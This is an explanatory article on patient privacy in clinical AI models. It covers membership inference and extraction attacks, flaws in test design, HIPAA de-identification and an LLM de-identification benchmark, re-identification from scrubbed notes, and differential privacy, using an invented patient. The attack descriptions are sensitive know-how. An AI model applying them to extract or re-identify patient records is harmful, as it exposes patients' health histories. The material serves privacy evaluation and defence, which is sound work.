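Near-chance results for membership inference attacks on models trained on web-scale data offer patients little reassurance, because clinical developers often train on much smaller collections for several epochs. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* reports that LiRA's success is strongly related to the ratio of test loss to training loss. If this holds for clinical language models, further epochs that lower training loss but not test loss would make patients' membership easier to detect.

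Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between membership and extraction. Of the 1,000 texts that the LiRA membership attack ranked as the most likely members, 713 were members. They then gave the model the first 50 tokens of these texts and calculated how likely it was to produce the next 50. Even for the member that was easiest to extract, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A membership attack can therefore succeed on text that is very hard to extract, so a low extraction rate does not show that a model resists membership attacks.

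### How a test can succeed for the wrong reason

A membership test is valid only if the members and non-members are otherwise alike. When Mireshghallah and colleagues replaced the MIMIC-III non-members with i2b2 notes, the loss attack's AUROC rose from 0.662 to 0.812, although the target model and its training data had not changed. The attack was partly distinguishing MIMIC-III notes from i2b2 notes. The perfect scores for i2b2 patients may reflect the same difference.

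Membership tests can also mislead when the members and non-members come from different periods. Hayes and colleagues criticize tests that count texts from before a model's training cutoff as members and later texts as non-members. Attacks have reached AUROCs of about 0.8 in such tests, but in controlled tests they often barely beat chance. A hospital could make this mistake by comparing training notes from 2022 with new notes from 2024. If the hospital had changed its note template or started using a new drug in between, an attack could succeed by distinguishing newer notes from older ones.

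A similar problem affects another of Mireshghallah and colleagues' experiments. When they attacked a BERT model trained with the patient's name at the start of every text, the AUROC of the reference attack rose from 0.900 to 0.960. But the non-member texts did not start with names. A model trained this way would probably give any text that starts with a name a higher probability than the reference model does, even if that text was not in its training data. Adding names to the non-member texts would have shown how much of the increase came from memorization.

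Shared text can cause the opposite error. Jagannatha and colleagues point out that standard instructions and copied passages appear in both training and test notes, which may make the two groups harder to tell apart. Notes from the same patient share even more text, so here too researchers have to keep them all in the same group.

### How an average hides individual risk

Suppose an attack identifies 1% of the training patients with certainty and does no better than chance on the other 99%. Its AUROC is

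$$0.01\times 1+0.99\times 0.5=0.505$$

which looks like a failed attack, although one patient in a hundred has no protection at all.

In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, published in Nature in June 2026, Moritz Knolle and colleagues attacked models based on seven clinical datasets that included medical images, electrocardiograms (ECGs) and electronic health records. According to TUM, the attacks failed for a large proportion of the data but linked some patients to a model with almost 100% certainty. Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought* reports that one dataset contained 21,799 ECGs and another 377,110 chest X-rays.

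In the same article, Knolle says the attack compares the target model's predicted probability for a patient's data with the probability from a model that has not seen those data. According to TUM, the attacker needs access to the target model, the patient's data, and computers running models based on the same type of data. An insider or someone with stolen records could meet these conditions more easily than a stranger.

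The risk varied between patients. Patients from under-represented minority groups tended to be over-represented in the top 1% of risk, Knolle told Physics World. Nature Asia's *Privacy risks from medical AI models* (2026) lists people with rare diseases, people from a minority racial or socioeconomic group, and people of the less common gender in a dataset as being at higher risk. Ntumba adds that how a hospital collected a patient's data could make the patient stand out. Larger models put more patients at high risk.

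Judging one person's risk requires training many models, because a single run can mislead. In Hayes and colleagues' experiments, the probability of correctly identifying a given training text had an average standard deviation of 0.143 across runs. For many texts this probability was close to 50%, so changing the order of the training data could change whether the text was identified. Those models were trained on web text for one epoch, and results may be more stable for records that a model has strongly memorized.

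### Rare diagnoses and distinctive records

In *Rare, Distinctive, Memorized*, an audit presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Parampottupadam, Sav and colleagues fine-tuned medical imaging models with and without particular test images and compared the loss on each image. The models memorized images in every combination of model design and dataset, but the rarest class was not the most memorized. This is evidence against concluding from the Nature study that patients with the rarest conditions always face the greatest risk.

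Memorization also depended on how much an image stood out. When the researchers applied the same grayscale change to two similarly rare classes, memorization rose in one and fell in the other. In a balanced dataset, where rarity could not explain the result, the change raised the memorization score from 0.004 to 0.480.

The Nature study reports that under-represented patients tend to face higher risk, while the audit shows that the frequency of a diagnosis does not determine how strongly a model memorizes an image. These findings are compatible because a rare disease may produce an X-ray that looks much like a common one, and a patient with a common disease may have an unusual implant that makes the image easy to recognize.

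Clinical text shows signs of both effects. Jagannatha and colleagues estimated how rare each MIMIC-III patient's set of diagnoses was and found that patients with rarer sets tended to have higher leakage. Mireshghallah and colleagues tried to predict which snippets their attack would flag. The best single predictor was the number of punctuation marks and other symbols. The attack had flagged 69% of the snippets picked out by this predictor, compared with 44% of all snippets. The number of digits did not help. Marta's HIV diagnosis may therefore matter less than an odd abbreviation or an unusual sentence about her job, and a hospital that gives extra protection only to patients with rare diagnoses could overlook others who are just as exposed.

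### What carries over to clinical language models

The Nature study examined diagnostic models, which sort patient data into classes. Knolle told Physics World that generative models are the next subject. The study's finding that averages can hide exposed individuals applies to any model, because a low average can include a few high values. However, the share of patients at high risk may be very different in a language model.

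Even among models trained on the same records, the effect of including a patient varies greatly with the type of model, so a rate measured on one type is a poor guide to another. In *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, a follow-up to the Nature study, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) trained 200 models on each of four datasets, using a random half of the patients each time. For emergency department records, including a patient in training significantly changed the predictions on 93.5% of the training records with a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees. The figure was 3.6% with a neural network and 0.8% with logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method.

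The follow-up also found that the effect can extend to records outside the training data. Including a patient's earlier records in the random forest's training data changed its predictions on 2.25% of that patient's later records. In an ECG dataset, some effects appeared more than 25 years after the patient's last training record. An attacker with only a recent test result might therefore be able to tell that a model was trained on the same patient's old ones.

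This effect can harm patients even if nobody attacks the model. In simulations, models trained on a patient's earlier records were more likely to miss a condition the patient developed later, because their predictions shifted toward the patient's earlier state of health. The increase in missed diagnoses was modest. Knolle and colleagues expect similar memorization effects in large language models but say these need separate study.

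Language models could be easier to attack than diagnostic classifiers, because they give a probability for every token in a note, while a classifier may give only a few probabilities for a whole record. The AUROC of Mireshghallah and colleagues' attack rose from 0.830 for snippets of 10 to 20 tokens to 0.900 for longer ones, and to 0.992 when they combined each patient's notes. Templated text makes attacks harder, because it adds many tokens that reveal nothing about membership. Measuring the net effect for individual patients would require auditing a clinical language model at the patient level, with many versions fine-tuned on different groups of patients.

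## Removing identifiers from notes before training

An attacker who prompts a model with a patient's name, birth date and appointment can extract that patient's history only if those details appeared near it in the training notes. Hospitals that train models on clinical text therefore often use software to remove identifiers first. The software misses some identifiers, and the details it leaves in, such as a job or a rare illness, can still identify a patient.

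### Safe Harbor and Expert Determination

HHS's *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) describes two ways to de-identify records under HIPAA. Under Safe Harbor, a hospital removes eighteen kinds of identifier, whether they belong to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers or household members:

- names
- places smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area that shares them
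- dates more exact than the year, and ages over 89
- telephone numbers, fax numbers, email addresses, web addresses and IP addresses
- Social Security, medical record, health plan, account and license numbers
- vehicle identifiers and device identifiers
- biometric identifiers such as fingerprints, and full-face photographs
- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code

The hospital must also have no "actual knowledge" that the remaining information could identify someone. In an example from HHS, a patient's record lists the occupation "former president of the State University", which the hospital would have to remove even though occupations are not on the list. Knowing about published research on re-identification does not by itself count as actual knowledge. The same rules cover free text and database fields.

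Under Expert Determination, someone with suitable statistical experience decides which details to remove or make less precise. The expert must conclude, and document, that the risk of an anticipated recipient identifying anyone by combining the data with other reasonably available information is "very small". HHS sets no number for "very small" because the risk depends on who receives the data and what else they can look up. An expert might replace exact ages with five-year ranges, delete a record that is too distinctive, or have the recipient agree in writing not to identify anyone. Some experts put a time limit on their approval because technology and the available public data change.

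In Marta's note, Safe Harbor would remove her name, the day and month of her birth and visit, and the name of the practice if Millbrook is a town. Her age, job and HIV diagnosis would stay. Dr. Okafor's name could stay too, because HHS does not require hospitals to remove clinicians' names. Anyone could then look up where Dr. Okafor works. An expert might notice this and remove the doctor's name, or change "school bus driver" to "driver".

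HHS acknowledges that both methods leave some risk of identification, but the Privacy Rule no longer restricts the use of data that meet either standard.

### Masks, surrogates and hiding in plain sight

De-identification software first finds the identifiers in a note and then replaces them, as Yogarajan, Mayo and Pfahringer (2018) explain in *A survey of automatic de-identification of longitudinal clinical narratives*. Rule-based systems look for patterns, such as the format of a telephone number, and for names that appear on a list. Machine learning systems learn from notes in which people have marked the identifiers. Many systems combine the two methods, and some developers now prompt a large language model to de-identify the notes.

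The replacement for an identifier can be a mask, which only names the type of identifier, or a surrogate, which is a realistic made-up value. Using surrogates is also called pseudonymization.

| Original | Masked | With surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Visit date: 14 March 2024 | Visit date: [DATE] | Visit date: 9 August 2024 |
| Provider: Dr. Samuel Okafor | Provider: [NAME] | Provider: Dr. Daniel Reyes |
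| Location: Millbrook Family Practice | Location: [PLACE] | Location: Oakhurst Family Practice |
| Patient: Marta Lindqvist, born 2 June 1981 | Patient: [NAME], born [DATE] | Patient: Elin Marsh, born 28 October 1981 |
| 42-year-old school bus driver, HIV-positive since 2015 | unchanged | unchanged |

Both surrogate dates are 148 days later than the real ones, so the patient is still 42 at the visit. Surrogates also have to be consistent across notes. If Marta becomes Elin Marsh in one note and Joan Pike in the next, a model cannot learn how her illness developed between visits.

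Surrogates also help hide the identifiers that the software missed, an effect researchers call "hiding in plain sight." Suppose the software finds 96 of every 100 names. If it masks them, a reader can tell that the four remaining names are real. If it replaces them with surrogates, the reader sees 100 names and, without other clues, each name has a 4% chance of being real.

A reader with other clues can pick out real identifiers much more reliably. If a note mentions Elin Marsh nine times and Marta Lindqvist once, Marta Lindqvist is probably the real name. Marta's former partner can search for "Lindqvist" without guessing which names are real. Surrogates also do little to hide an identifier that the software misses every time, such as a hospital's abbreviation for itself, because it recurs in thousands of notes while the surrogates around it vary.

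The same limits apply to a model trained on such notes. A stranger who gets the model to write a patient's name cannot tell whether the name is real. But if the software missed Marta's name in one note, the model may have learned to connect it with her history, and someone who already knows her name can put it in a prompt to try to extract that history.

### A test at Texas Children's Hospital

Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, measured how many identifiers current software misses. Three trained annotators marked 5,322 identifiers in 100 randomly selected notes from the pediatric cancer service of Texas Children's Hospital in Houston. The researchers then tested eight large language models, two purpose-built systems and two simpler programs. They gave the language models HIPAA's eighteen categories of identifiers and asked them to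 replace the identifiers with placeholders, leaving the rest of the text unchanged.

In the table, recall is the share of marked identifiers that a system removed. Precision is the share of its removals that matched a marked identifier. The precision figures with "about" were calculated from the recall and combined scores the researchers reported.

| System | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules only | 57.4% | 96.4% |
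| Stanford TiDE, without patient lists | 75.9% | about 80% |
| General-purpose name finder plus rules | 77.3% | 34.4% |
| OpenMed PII | 80.1% | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.1% | about 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.0% | 88.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 96.9% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 98.3% | 69.8% |

TiDE normally also checks each note against a list of that patient's known identifiers. Palacios and colleagues turned this check off so that every system worked from the note alone. Their results may therefore understate how well TiDE performs in a hospital. DeepSeek V3.2 found the most identifiers, but it also removed more than 2,000 pieces of text that the annotators had not marked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best balance of recall and precision.

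Sonnet missed 211 identifiers in 100 notes, or about two per note. The same figure follows from the number of identifiers in an average note and the share that Sonnet missed:

$$53.2\times(1-0.96)\approx 2.1$$

Sixty-one of the misses were local terms: 38 abbreviations for institutions (such as "TCH" for the hospital itself), 15 names of buildings or facilities (such as "Mark Wallace Tower"), and 8 department or clinic codes. A list of legal categories does not show that "TCH" identifies a hospital, and the models treated it as a medical abbreviation.

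When the researchers described most of these local terms in the prompt, Sonnet's local misses fell from 61 to 13. But its average precision fell from 88.1% to 80.7% because it removed more clinical text. Adding examples of text to leave alone raised precision to 82.9%, with recall at 96.9%. The researchers wrote both prompts after studying errors in these 100 notes, so the gains might be smaller on new notes.

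A count of missed identifiers is a poor measure of harm unless it is broken down by type. A leftover hospital abbreviation such as "TCH" could considerably narrow the search for a patient in a collection from many hospitals, but it reveals nothing new if everyone knows which hospital trained the model. Palacios and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which the privacy researcher Latanya Sweeney examined discharge records from Washington State. The records contained the hospital, diagnosis and attending physician but no names or addresses. Using news reports about 81 named patients, Sweeney matched 35 of them to a single record each.

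Dates made up 72% of the identifiers at Texas Children's, so overall recall mostly reflects how well a system finds dates. A leftover surname is more dangerous than a leftover date, and Sonnet's average recall for names was 92.8%. The notes contained nearly 1,200 names, so at that rate about 85 would remain, some of them the names of staff.

### Genuine identifiers that counted as errors

The annotators had missed identifiers too. Across the 100 notes, the language models removed 414 items that the annotators had not marked, and the scoring counted each as a false positive. Palacios and colleagues chose the ten notes with the largest disagreements, and an expert reviewed 49 of the items in them and found that all were genuine identifiers. But those 49 items included only 22 different terms, and the notes were not a random sample, so the result does not show that all 414 were genuine.

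Marking those 22 terms wherever they occurred in the ten notes added 227 identifiers to the original 1,531. With the basic prompt, Sonnet's recall on these notes then fell from 97.2% to 84.7%, and its misses rose from about four per note to about 27. The researchers chose these notes because they expected to find missing identifiers there, so 27 is not typical. But two misses per note is probably too low for the full set, and even the corrected count leaves out any identifier that both the annotators and the models overlooked.

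A hospital that tests its de-identification software against human annotations needs to check the apparent false positives as well as the misses. Otherwise it may reject the software because it flagged real identifiers that the annotators did not know to look for.

### Why an error rate does not transfer

The number of identifiers that de-identification misses depends on how many each note contains and how easy they are to find, and both vary widely. Two misses per note would leave about 800,000 identifiers in the 378,035 family-practice notes that Ronaghi and colleagues used, but there is no good reason to expect that number.

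The detection rates of de-identification systems vary even within one hospital. Palacios and colleagues also tested the systems on 49 neurology notes from Texas Children's. TiDE had found 75.9% of the identifiers in the cancer notes, but it found about 97% of those in the neurology notes, with or without its patient lists. A different group had annotated the neurology notes, which contained only about eight marked identifiers each, mostly of the standard kinds.

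*Not What the Doctor Ordered* (Aghakasiri, Zambare et al., 2025) found a similar difference with Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights. The researchers tested it on 204 letters referring patients to rheumatologists and on 2,000 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III. Both sets came with real identifiers removed, so the researchers inserted invented ones. Llama's recall was 99% on the letters and 94% on the summaries, which left about one identifying token for every three letters and more than four per summary. Some of the gap may come from the prompt, which the researchers developed on the letters and then adapted. The definitions also differed, since names of doctors and clinics did not count as identifiers in the letters. Document length may also matter. The combined score for precision and recall fell by 5% to 25% as documents got longer for all three systems whose results the researchers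 broke down by length.

A 2016 competition tested how well systems remove identifiers from an unfamiliar type of note. According to Yogarajan and colleagues, teams first ran their existing systems on psychiatric records without adjusting them. The best combined score was 0.80, and the seventh-best team scored only 0.19. After training on psychiatric records, the best team reached 0.91. To measure its own error rate, a hospital has to annotate a sample of its notes from each department and document type it plans to use.

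### Clinical facts lost along the way

Removing too much text can make the notes less useful for training. To measure this, Aghakasiri and colleagues sampled 500 pieces of text that each of three systems had wrongly removed. A computer scientist and a physician judged whether each removal changed clinically relevant information. For Llama 3.3, 89 of the 500 removals changed such information in the referral letters and 252 in the discharge summaries. Physicians rated about three-quarters of these changes as having a high clinical impact.

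The number of wrong removals matters as much as the share that damages clinical information. On the letters, a combination of ClinicalBERT and Microsoft's Presidio damaged clinical information in only 14 of 500 sampled errors. But it made about twelve times as many errors as Llama, so it probably did more damage in total. Applying the sampled rates to all errors gives roughly four damaging removals per letter for the combination and two for Llama.

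Replacing identifiers with surrogates can introduce false facts. If software mistakes "Parkinson" for a surname and replaces it with "Marsh", a note about Parkinson's disease becomes a note about Marsh's disease. Masking the word would also remove the correct name, but it would leave a visible gap instead of a false one.

In *Downstream Task Performance of BERT Models Pre-Trained Using Automatically De-Identified Clinical Data* (2022), Thomas Vakili, Hercules Dalianis and colleagues at Stockholm University tested whether such errors make models noticeably worse. They continued the pretraining of a Swedish BERT model on three versions of a large collection of clinical notes: one unaltered, one with surrogates in place of identifiers, and one without the sentences in which the software had found an identifier. The models trained on de-identified text did as well on six clinical tasks as the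 model trained on the original.

A follow-up, *End-to-end pseudonymization of fine-tuned clinical BERT models* (2024), also used surrogates in the task-specific fine-tuning data. This reduced performance only minimally across five tasks. The results are good evidence for pseudonymizing notes before training a model that classifies text or finds terms in it. Such a model can tolerate a few corrupted sentences. A generative model that drafts notes might reproduce the corruptions, but these studies did not test one.

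### What a model memorizes from de-identified notes

De-identification changes what a model can memorize, but the model still learns the remaining text in the same way. For example, after a patient's name is masked, "HIV-positive" is still an unlikely continuation of "42-year-old school bus driver", so each training step on the note raises its probability about as much as it would have with the name included.

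Li and colleagues found that Me-LLaMA, which was trained on notes that had already been de-identified, still reproduced 30-token runs from MIMIC-III in 15.32% of cases, compared with 0.10% for its base model, Llama 2. For 50-token runs, the rates were 5.41% and 0.02%. The comparison is inexact because Me-LLaMA has 13 billion weights and the Llama 2 model they tested has 7 billion, but size is unlikely to explain a roughly 150-fold gap, since a tenfold increase in the size of Meditron only doubled the share of guidelines it reproduced from. As with the Yale models, some of the gap probably comes from templated text, which here includes MIMIC's placeholders.

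The matching passages probably contain few real names. Aghakasiri and colleagues checked 2,000 disagreements between their systems' output and MIMIC-III's labels and found only four real identifiers that the original de-identification had missed, all single initials. The passages can still contain what a patient told a doctor, like the account of a father's death in the Yale outputs.

Removing identifiers takes away the most effective prompt so far for an attacker who knows Marta, her appointment details. Masked notes don't contain those details, and a model trained on notes with surrogates has learned to connect her history with the surrogate name Elin Marsh. The attacker would have to use details that remain in the text, such as age and occupation. Such details alone did not work against Ronaghi and colleagues' model, but a model trained without names and birth dates might rely more on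 them to distinguish patients. Training the same model on a de-identified copy of the notes and repeating the attacks would show how much protection de-identification provides.

Removing identifiers gives much less protection against someone who holds part of a de-identified note. A research partner, for example, can prompt the model with the same masked text it was trained on, so the missing names do not hinder extraction.

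Membership inference can also work on models trained on de-identified notes. Mireshghallah and colleagues' attack succeeded against models trained on MIMIC-III, which has no real patient names. In *Using Membership Inference Attacks to Evaluate Privacy-Preserving Language Modeling Fails for Pseudonymizing Data* (2023), Vakili and Dalianis found that a membership inference attack on a clinical BERT model showed no benefit from pseudonymization. They concluded that such attacks may be the wrong way to measure whether names are protected. An attack that tests whether a model has seen a text tends to give the same result whether the name in it is real or invented. A hospital that relies on a membership test alone could therefore overlook a real benefit of de-identification. Testing only for leaked names could miss memorized histories.

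### Finding patients from scrubbed notes

Removing all eighteen kinds of identifier perfectly would still leave clues to who a patient is. In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much these clues reveal. Their attacker has the de-identified notes and uses a language model to infer facts about the patients. The attack doesn't rely on memorization and works on patients whose notes the model has never seen. The test measures the risk of sharing de-identified notes. Someone with access only to a model trained on those notes would first have to extract a passage from it.

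The researchers collected 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients at NYU Langone and scrubbed them with Philter, a widely used de-identification program. They fine-tuned BERT models on the notes of 80% of the patients to predict the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether the patient lived in a richer or poorer area, and the year and month of the note. They tested the models on notes from other patients.

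Sex was the easiest to predict, with an accuracy above 99.7%, and Safe Harbor does not require its removal. For the patient's borough, the AUROC depended on what the model could read:

| Text available to the model | AUROC for borough |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 0.5857 |
| Scrubbed note | 0.7835 |
| Full note | 0.8278 |

Scrubbing therefore made the borough only slightly harder to predict. Jiang and colleagues conclude that most of the risk comes from medical and other content that the law treats as safe to share. Diagnoses vary between neighborhoods, and a mention of an expensive hobby such as dressage suggests a wealthy one.

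The small gap could have other causes. The AUROC for full notes is well below 1, presumably because many notes never mention where the patient lives, which would leave little for scrubbing to remove. Philter may also have missed some identifiers. NYU Langone has three main locations, and a leftover building name or a template used at only one of them could reveal which one a patient visited, and so probably the borough. The Texas results suggest that software overlooks terms like these. Counting the local terms left in the scrubbed notes would help to separate these explanations.

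### From six guesses to one patient

In the second stage, the attacker looks for people in a patient database who match the predicted facts and picks one at random. If *G* is the probability that the matching group includes the right patient and the group has *n* people, the chance of success is

$$P_{\text{re-id}}=\frac{G}{n}$$

For example, if the group includes the right patient 20% of the time and has 59 people, the attacker has a 0.34% chance of picking the right patient. Accepting several values for a fact, such as Brooklyn or Queens, makes the group more likely to include the patient but also makes it larger. Jiang and colleagues tried every combination on about 17,000 patients. The best had a success rate of 0.34%, or about 58 correct matches, compared with 0.0091%, or one or two matches, for an attacker who always guesses the most common values.

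The experiment makes the strong assumption that the attacker has a complete database of the patients, with all six facts for each. According to HHS, linking a record to a person requires a distinctive record, a source with names, and a way to relate the two. The NYU attack demonstrates a way to relate them but assumes the attacker already has the source. A voter list has names and addresses but does not show who visited a hospital in March or who pays for their care. An insurer, a hospital employee, or a criminal with stolen billing records might have all of this. The attacker also needs notes with known answers to train the prediction models, although as few as 1,000 were enough to beat chance.

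Even with the database, the attacker is wrong more than 99.6% of the time and cannot tell which matches are right, so the attack is nearly useless for learning about a particular stranger. Jiang and colleagues reply that their attacker is deliberately simple. A real one could use a far stronger model and search social media for the people in the matching group. The attack also ignores distinctive facts in the notes, such as Marta's job. A group of 59 people is unlikely to include two school bus drivers, so anyone who could look up the members' jobs would have a good chance of picking her out.

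### What risk is acceptable

Jiang and colleagues apply the 0.34% rate to larger populations, estimating that an attacker could identify about 170 patients in a collection the size of MIMIC-IV and more than 800,000 in the urban population of the United States. These estimates assume that the rate stays the same as the database grows, but the formula implies that it would fall. In a database ten times as large, about ten times as many people would match the same six facts, so each guess would be about a tenth as likely to be right, and the number of correct matches would stay roughly constant. A national database would make this attack harder unless the attacker also had more detailed facts.

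The researchers make the ethical argument that, regardless of those totals, even a low probability of being identified is a serious breach for someone with a rare history or a marginalized identity, particularly when patients do not know that the risk exists. The risk also varies widely around the 0.34% average, since someone who shares the six facts with three other people is much easier to find than someone who shares them with 300. HIPAA sets no threshold for how much risk is acceptable.

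Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford, agrees that de-identification cannot guarantee privacy. In Stanford HAI's *De-Identifying Medical Patient Data Doesn’t Protect Our Privacy* (2021), Shah argues that better technical methods are a distraction and could make the data useless for research if taken too far. Shah would rely on law to protect patients, and would let researchers use health records under the same kind of confidentiality that applies when a doctor shares them with a physical therapist. Jiang and colleagues also support legal liability, but as a backup to technical safeguards, and they would add controls before anyone receives the data. They propose stricter vetting and regular audits for riskier datasets, and a check that the scientific value justifies the risk.

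The legal approach suits a known group of researchers who can lose their access or face penalties. It is harder to apply to a model that anyone can download, because the hospital may never learn who has queried it or what they found. Jiang and colleagues recommend applying the same privacy precautions to a model fine-tuned on de-identified notes as to the notes themselves. They consider synthetic data made with differential privacy a promising technical method, because its privacy guarantee does not depend on recognizing which words identify a patient.

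## Differential privacy in fine-tuning

Differential privacy (DP) limits how much any one record can change the trained model, whatever the record contains. It also makes the model learn less medicine from the notes. How well DP protects a patient depends heavily on whether "one record" means a single note or everything the hospital has on that patient.

### The definition

Training involves chance, so running it twice on the same notes produces two different models. A training algorithm *A* satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ by one record and any set *S* of possible models,

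$$\Pr[A(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S]+\delta$$

Suppose *D* contains one of Marta's notes, *D′* is the same collection without it, and *S* contains every model that writes "HIV-positive" in response to her appointment details. Suppose also that training without the note produces such a model 1% of the time. At ε = 2, training with the note can produce one at most 7.4% of the time, plus δ, because e² is about 7.4. A smaller ε forces the two probabilities closer together.

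The δ term allows for rare failures. An algorithm that published each record in full with probability δ would satisfy the definition, so at δ = 10⁻⁵ a collection of 100,000 notes could expose one note on average. Developers therefore try to keep δ well below one divided by the number of records.

*Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes two useful properties of differential privacy, post-processing and composition. Post-processing means that nobody can weaken the privacy guarantee by anything they do with the finished model, unless they go back to the private data. The guarantee therefore covers every possible prompt, including attacks not yet invented. Composition means that privacy losses add up when a developer reuses the same records. By simple addition, a hospital that releases three models trained on the same notes at ε = 2 each has a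 total privacy loss of ε = 6.

### How DP-SGD works

The usual way to train a model with this guarantee is DP-SGD, a modified form of stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a model's weights in small steps. In each step, the software:

1. picks a random batch, giving every example the same small chance of selection
2. calculates a separate gradient for each example, which shows how that example alone would change the weights
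3. clips the gradients, shrinking any that are longer than a limit *C* to exactly *C*
4. adds the clipped gradients together, adds random noise, and updates the weights with the result.

For a batch of *B* examples with gradients *g*₁ to *g*<sub>B</sub>, the noisy average gradient is

$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right)+\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2C^2 I)\right)$$

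where σ sets the amount of noise relative to the clipping limit.

Improbable details tend to produce large gradients, so clipping has the most effect on notes that contain them. In an invented example with *C* and σ both equal to 1, Marta's note has a gradient of length 8, which clipping cuts to 1. In the same batch, 400 other notes contain the standard review of systems, and each pushes the weights by 0.3 in the same direction, for a total of 120. The noise in any one direction is typically about 1, so it barely affects that total but is about as large as the most Marta's note can contribute.

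A note may enter the batch in many steps and reveal a little more each time. A program called a privacy accountant calculates the total ε from the noise level, the number of steps and the chance that a given example enters a batch. If that chance is small, the developer needs less noise. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a general model with a billion weights that Google pretrained with DP-SGD. After 100,000 steps with σ of only 0.61, ε was 2, because each batch contained about one in 25,000 of the training sequences. A hospital with 40,000 notes would have to train on one or two notes at a time to match that rate. In practice it has to use larger batches and more noise, which is one reason that private training reduces accuracy more on small clinical collections.

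Developers can combine DP-SGD with LoRA by clipping the gradients of the small added matrices and adding noise only to those gradients. They also have to be careful about any other decision they base on the private data, because it can leak information too. Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, use a second learning program to adjust the clipping limits and noise during training, based on the loss and gradient sizes in each batch before noise is added. The accounting formula covers the noisy updates but not what leaks through these adjustments, so the true ε could be higher than the stated one. *DP-SelFT* (2026) describes a method for choosing which layers receive the noisy updates. It lists the privacy loss from this choice among the main obstacles, and uses differentially private synthetic data to help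 make it.

DP-SGD is also slow because it has to handle each example's gradient separately. According to Das and colleagues, it can take up to 20 times as long as ordinary training.

### A limit on membership inference

The definition puts a ceiling on how well any membership attack can work. Let *S* be the set of models for which an attack flags Marta's note as training data. If the note was in the data, the chance that training produces a model in *S* is the attack's true-positive rate (TPR). If it was not, that chance is the false-positive rate (FPR). Substituting these into the definition gives

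$$\text{TPR}\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR}+\delta$$

The same reasoning applies to the models for which the attack does not flag the note, and gives 1 − FPR ≤ e<sup>ε</sup>(1 − TPR) + δ. If δ is small enough to ignore, the two inequalities together limit the AUROC to

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

The table shows the resulting ceilings. The last column is for an attacker who starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that the note was in the training data.

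| ε | Highest TPR at an FPR of 0.1% | Highest AUROC | Attacker's highest estimate after a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 0.525 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.731 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 0.881 | 6.9% |
| 6 | 40% | 0.998 | 80% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.9997 | 97% |

These ceilings hold even for an attacker who knows every other record in the training data, and real attacks may fall far below them. At ε = 2, the guarantee is useful by itself. At ε = 6, it allows an attack that identifies 40% of the training records while wrongly flagging only one in a thousand records that were not used in training. At ε = 8, it allows almost perfect attacks. Experiments on clinical text commonly use budgets between 2 and 8. At the upper end of that range, patients' privacy depends mostly on real attacks being weaker than the guarantee allows.

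### Protecting a note or a patient

The developer decides what counts as one record. In most research on language models it is one training example, which for clinical text usually means a note or part of a note. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, point out that people with more records then get weaker protection. By a basic rule known as group privacy, training that protects each record at (ε, δ) protects a person with *k* records at

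$$\left(k\varepsilon,\;\;\delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\right)$$

The family-practice patients in Ronaghi and colleagues' study had about 14 notes each. If training protects every note at ε = 2, the group privacy rule gives ε = 28 for a patient with 14 notes, so that patient's records as a whole could make some outcome more than a trillion times as likely. If δ is 10⁻⁵ per note, the rule gives a δ of over two million for the patient. A probability can't exceed 1, so the rule gives the patient no guarantee. This calculation doesn't rule out a leak, but it doesn't show that the model leaks either. Tighter calculations exist for DP-SGD.

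A model could learn the line about HIV without violating a note-level guarantee, because the line was copied into Marta's other notes.

Some guarantees cover even less than a note. The one for *VaultGemma* applies to sequences of 1,024 tokens and treats repeated sequences as separate records. Marta's 14 notes, at about 2,645 tokens each, would fill about 36 such sequences. If ε is 2 for each sequence, adding these values gives ε = 72 for Marta. An ε of 2 therefore protects her least when it applies per sequence, more when it applies per note, and most when it applies per patient.

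### Patient-level training

A developer can instead make the patient the unit of protection. Chua and colleagues compared two ways to do this for people who contribute several texts. In the first, the developer keeps at most *k* texts per person and uses the group privacy rule to calculate how much noise is needed to cover all of them. The second, user-wise DP-SGD, picks a random batch of people in each step, averages the gradients from several of each person's texts, and clips that average. The clipping would give Marta the same maximum influence on a training step whether she had two notes or 200.

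The researchers fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model on 240,173 emails from employees of the energy company Enron, treating each sender as one unit. Senders had an average of 13.2 emails, close to the 14 notes per family-practice patient. However, half the senders had two or fewer, and one had 5,049. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

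| Privacy budget per sender | Group privacy | User-wise DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 33.50 | 33.36 |
| ε = 3 | 31.01 | 30.98 |
| ε = 8 | 28.51 | 28.32 |

Without noise, perplexity was 18.64, so protecting senders raised it substantially even at ε = 8. The increase was much smaller on a collection of book summaries, with each book as a unit, where perplexity was about 24 without noise and about 27 at all these budgets. These increases include the general effect of DP-SGD as well as the extra effect of protecting people instead of single texts.

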